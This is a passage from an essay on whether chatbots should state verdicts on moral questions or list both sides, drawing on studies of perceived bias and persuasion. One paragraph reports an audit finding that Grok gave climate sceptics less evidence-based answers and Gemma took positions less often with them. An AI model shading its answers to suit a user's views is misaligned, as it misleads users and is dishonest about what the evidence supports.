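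When a student asks about a moral disagreement, a chatbot could avoid implying that the two sides are equal by giving the arguments first, then saying that one side's case is much weaker and asking the student which one. Like the mathematics pupils in Warnick and Smith's example, the student knows that there is an answer but still has to do the reasoning. This would be a poor way to treat a frightened teenager who asks whether his parents are right to send him for conversion therapy.

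### People who disagree may stop listening

The people who most need to hear that a question is settled are those who think otherwise, but a verdict will annoy them, and it is useless if they close the window. In the study by Stray and colleagues, participants gave low ratings to 14 per cent of the one-sided replies they read and to 4 per cent of the balanced ones. One participant thought an answer on birthright citizenship seemed biased because it called the opposing view "deeply difficult to defend", a phrase that is more or less a weight-of-evidence statement.

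Suspicion of bias also makes chatbots less convincing. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception they held. Some had first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, among those who saw the strongest one.

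The warned participants still changed their minds substantially, and they kept listening. They wrote and argued more than those who had no warning, and 22.1 per cent of them reversed their view completely, against 34.4 per cent of the unwarned. Listing both sides also puts people off. Conservatives' approval of the balanced reply on abortion was 26 per cent lower than their approval of a reply on their own side, which Stray and colleagues put down to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant complained about a balanced reply on school vouchers, saying there are "not two sides of this coin".

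These experiments are limited because participants had agreed to take part and had a task to finish. Real users can leave, and a parent who dislikes one chatbot's verdict can look for another that agrees. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warned participants were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. Their experiment was about economics, and people may accept correction more readily on that than on sex or religion.

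Some chatbots already adjust their answers to their users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found that Grok gave climate sceptics less evidence-based answers than other people, and that Google's Gemma took a position in only 52 to 58 per cent of its replies to them. Such users may keep listening, but they hear less of what the evidence supports. If a chatbot keeps a parent's attention by giving him a list that makes conversion therapy look reasonable, that attention does not help his son.

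A company that still favors listing arguments could at least have its chatbot end the list with an explanation such as "I don't give verdicts on moral questions, so don't take this list to mean that the arguments are equally strong." This is close to what Fisher and colleagues call output transparency. It may not fully remove the impression of parity, since Koehler's film experiments suggest that two opposed opinions affect people's estimates even when they know the real numbers. The chatbot would also still not have answered someone who asked whether it was wrong to intern Japanese Americans.
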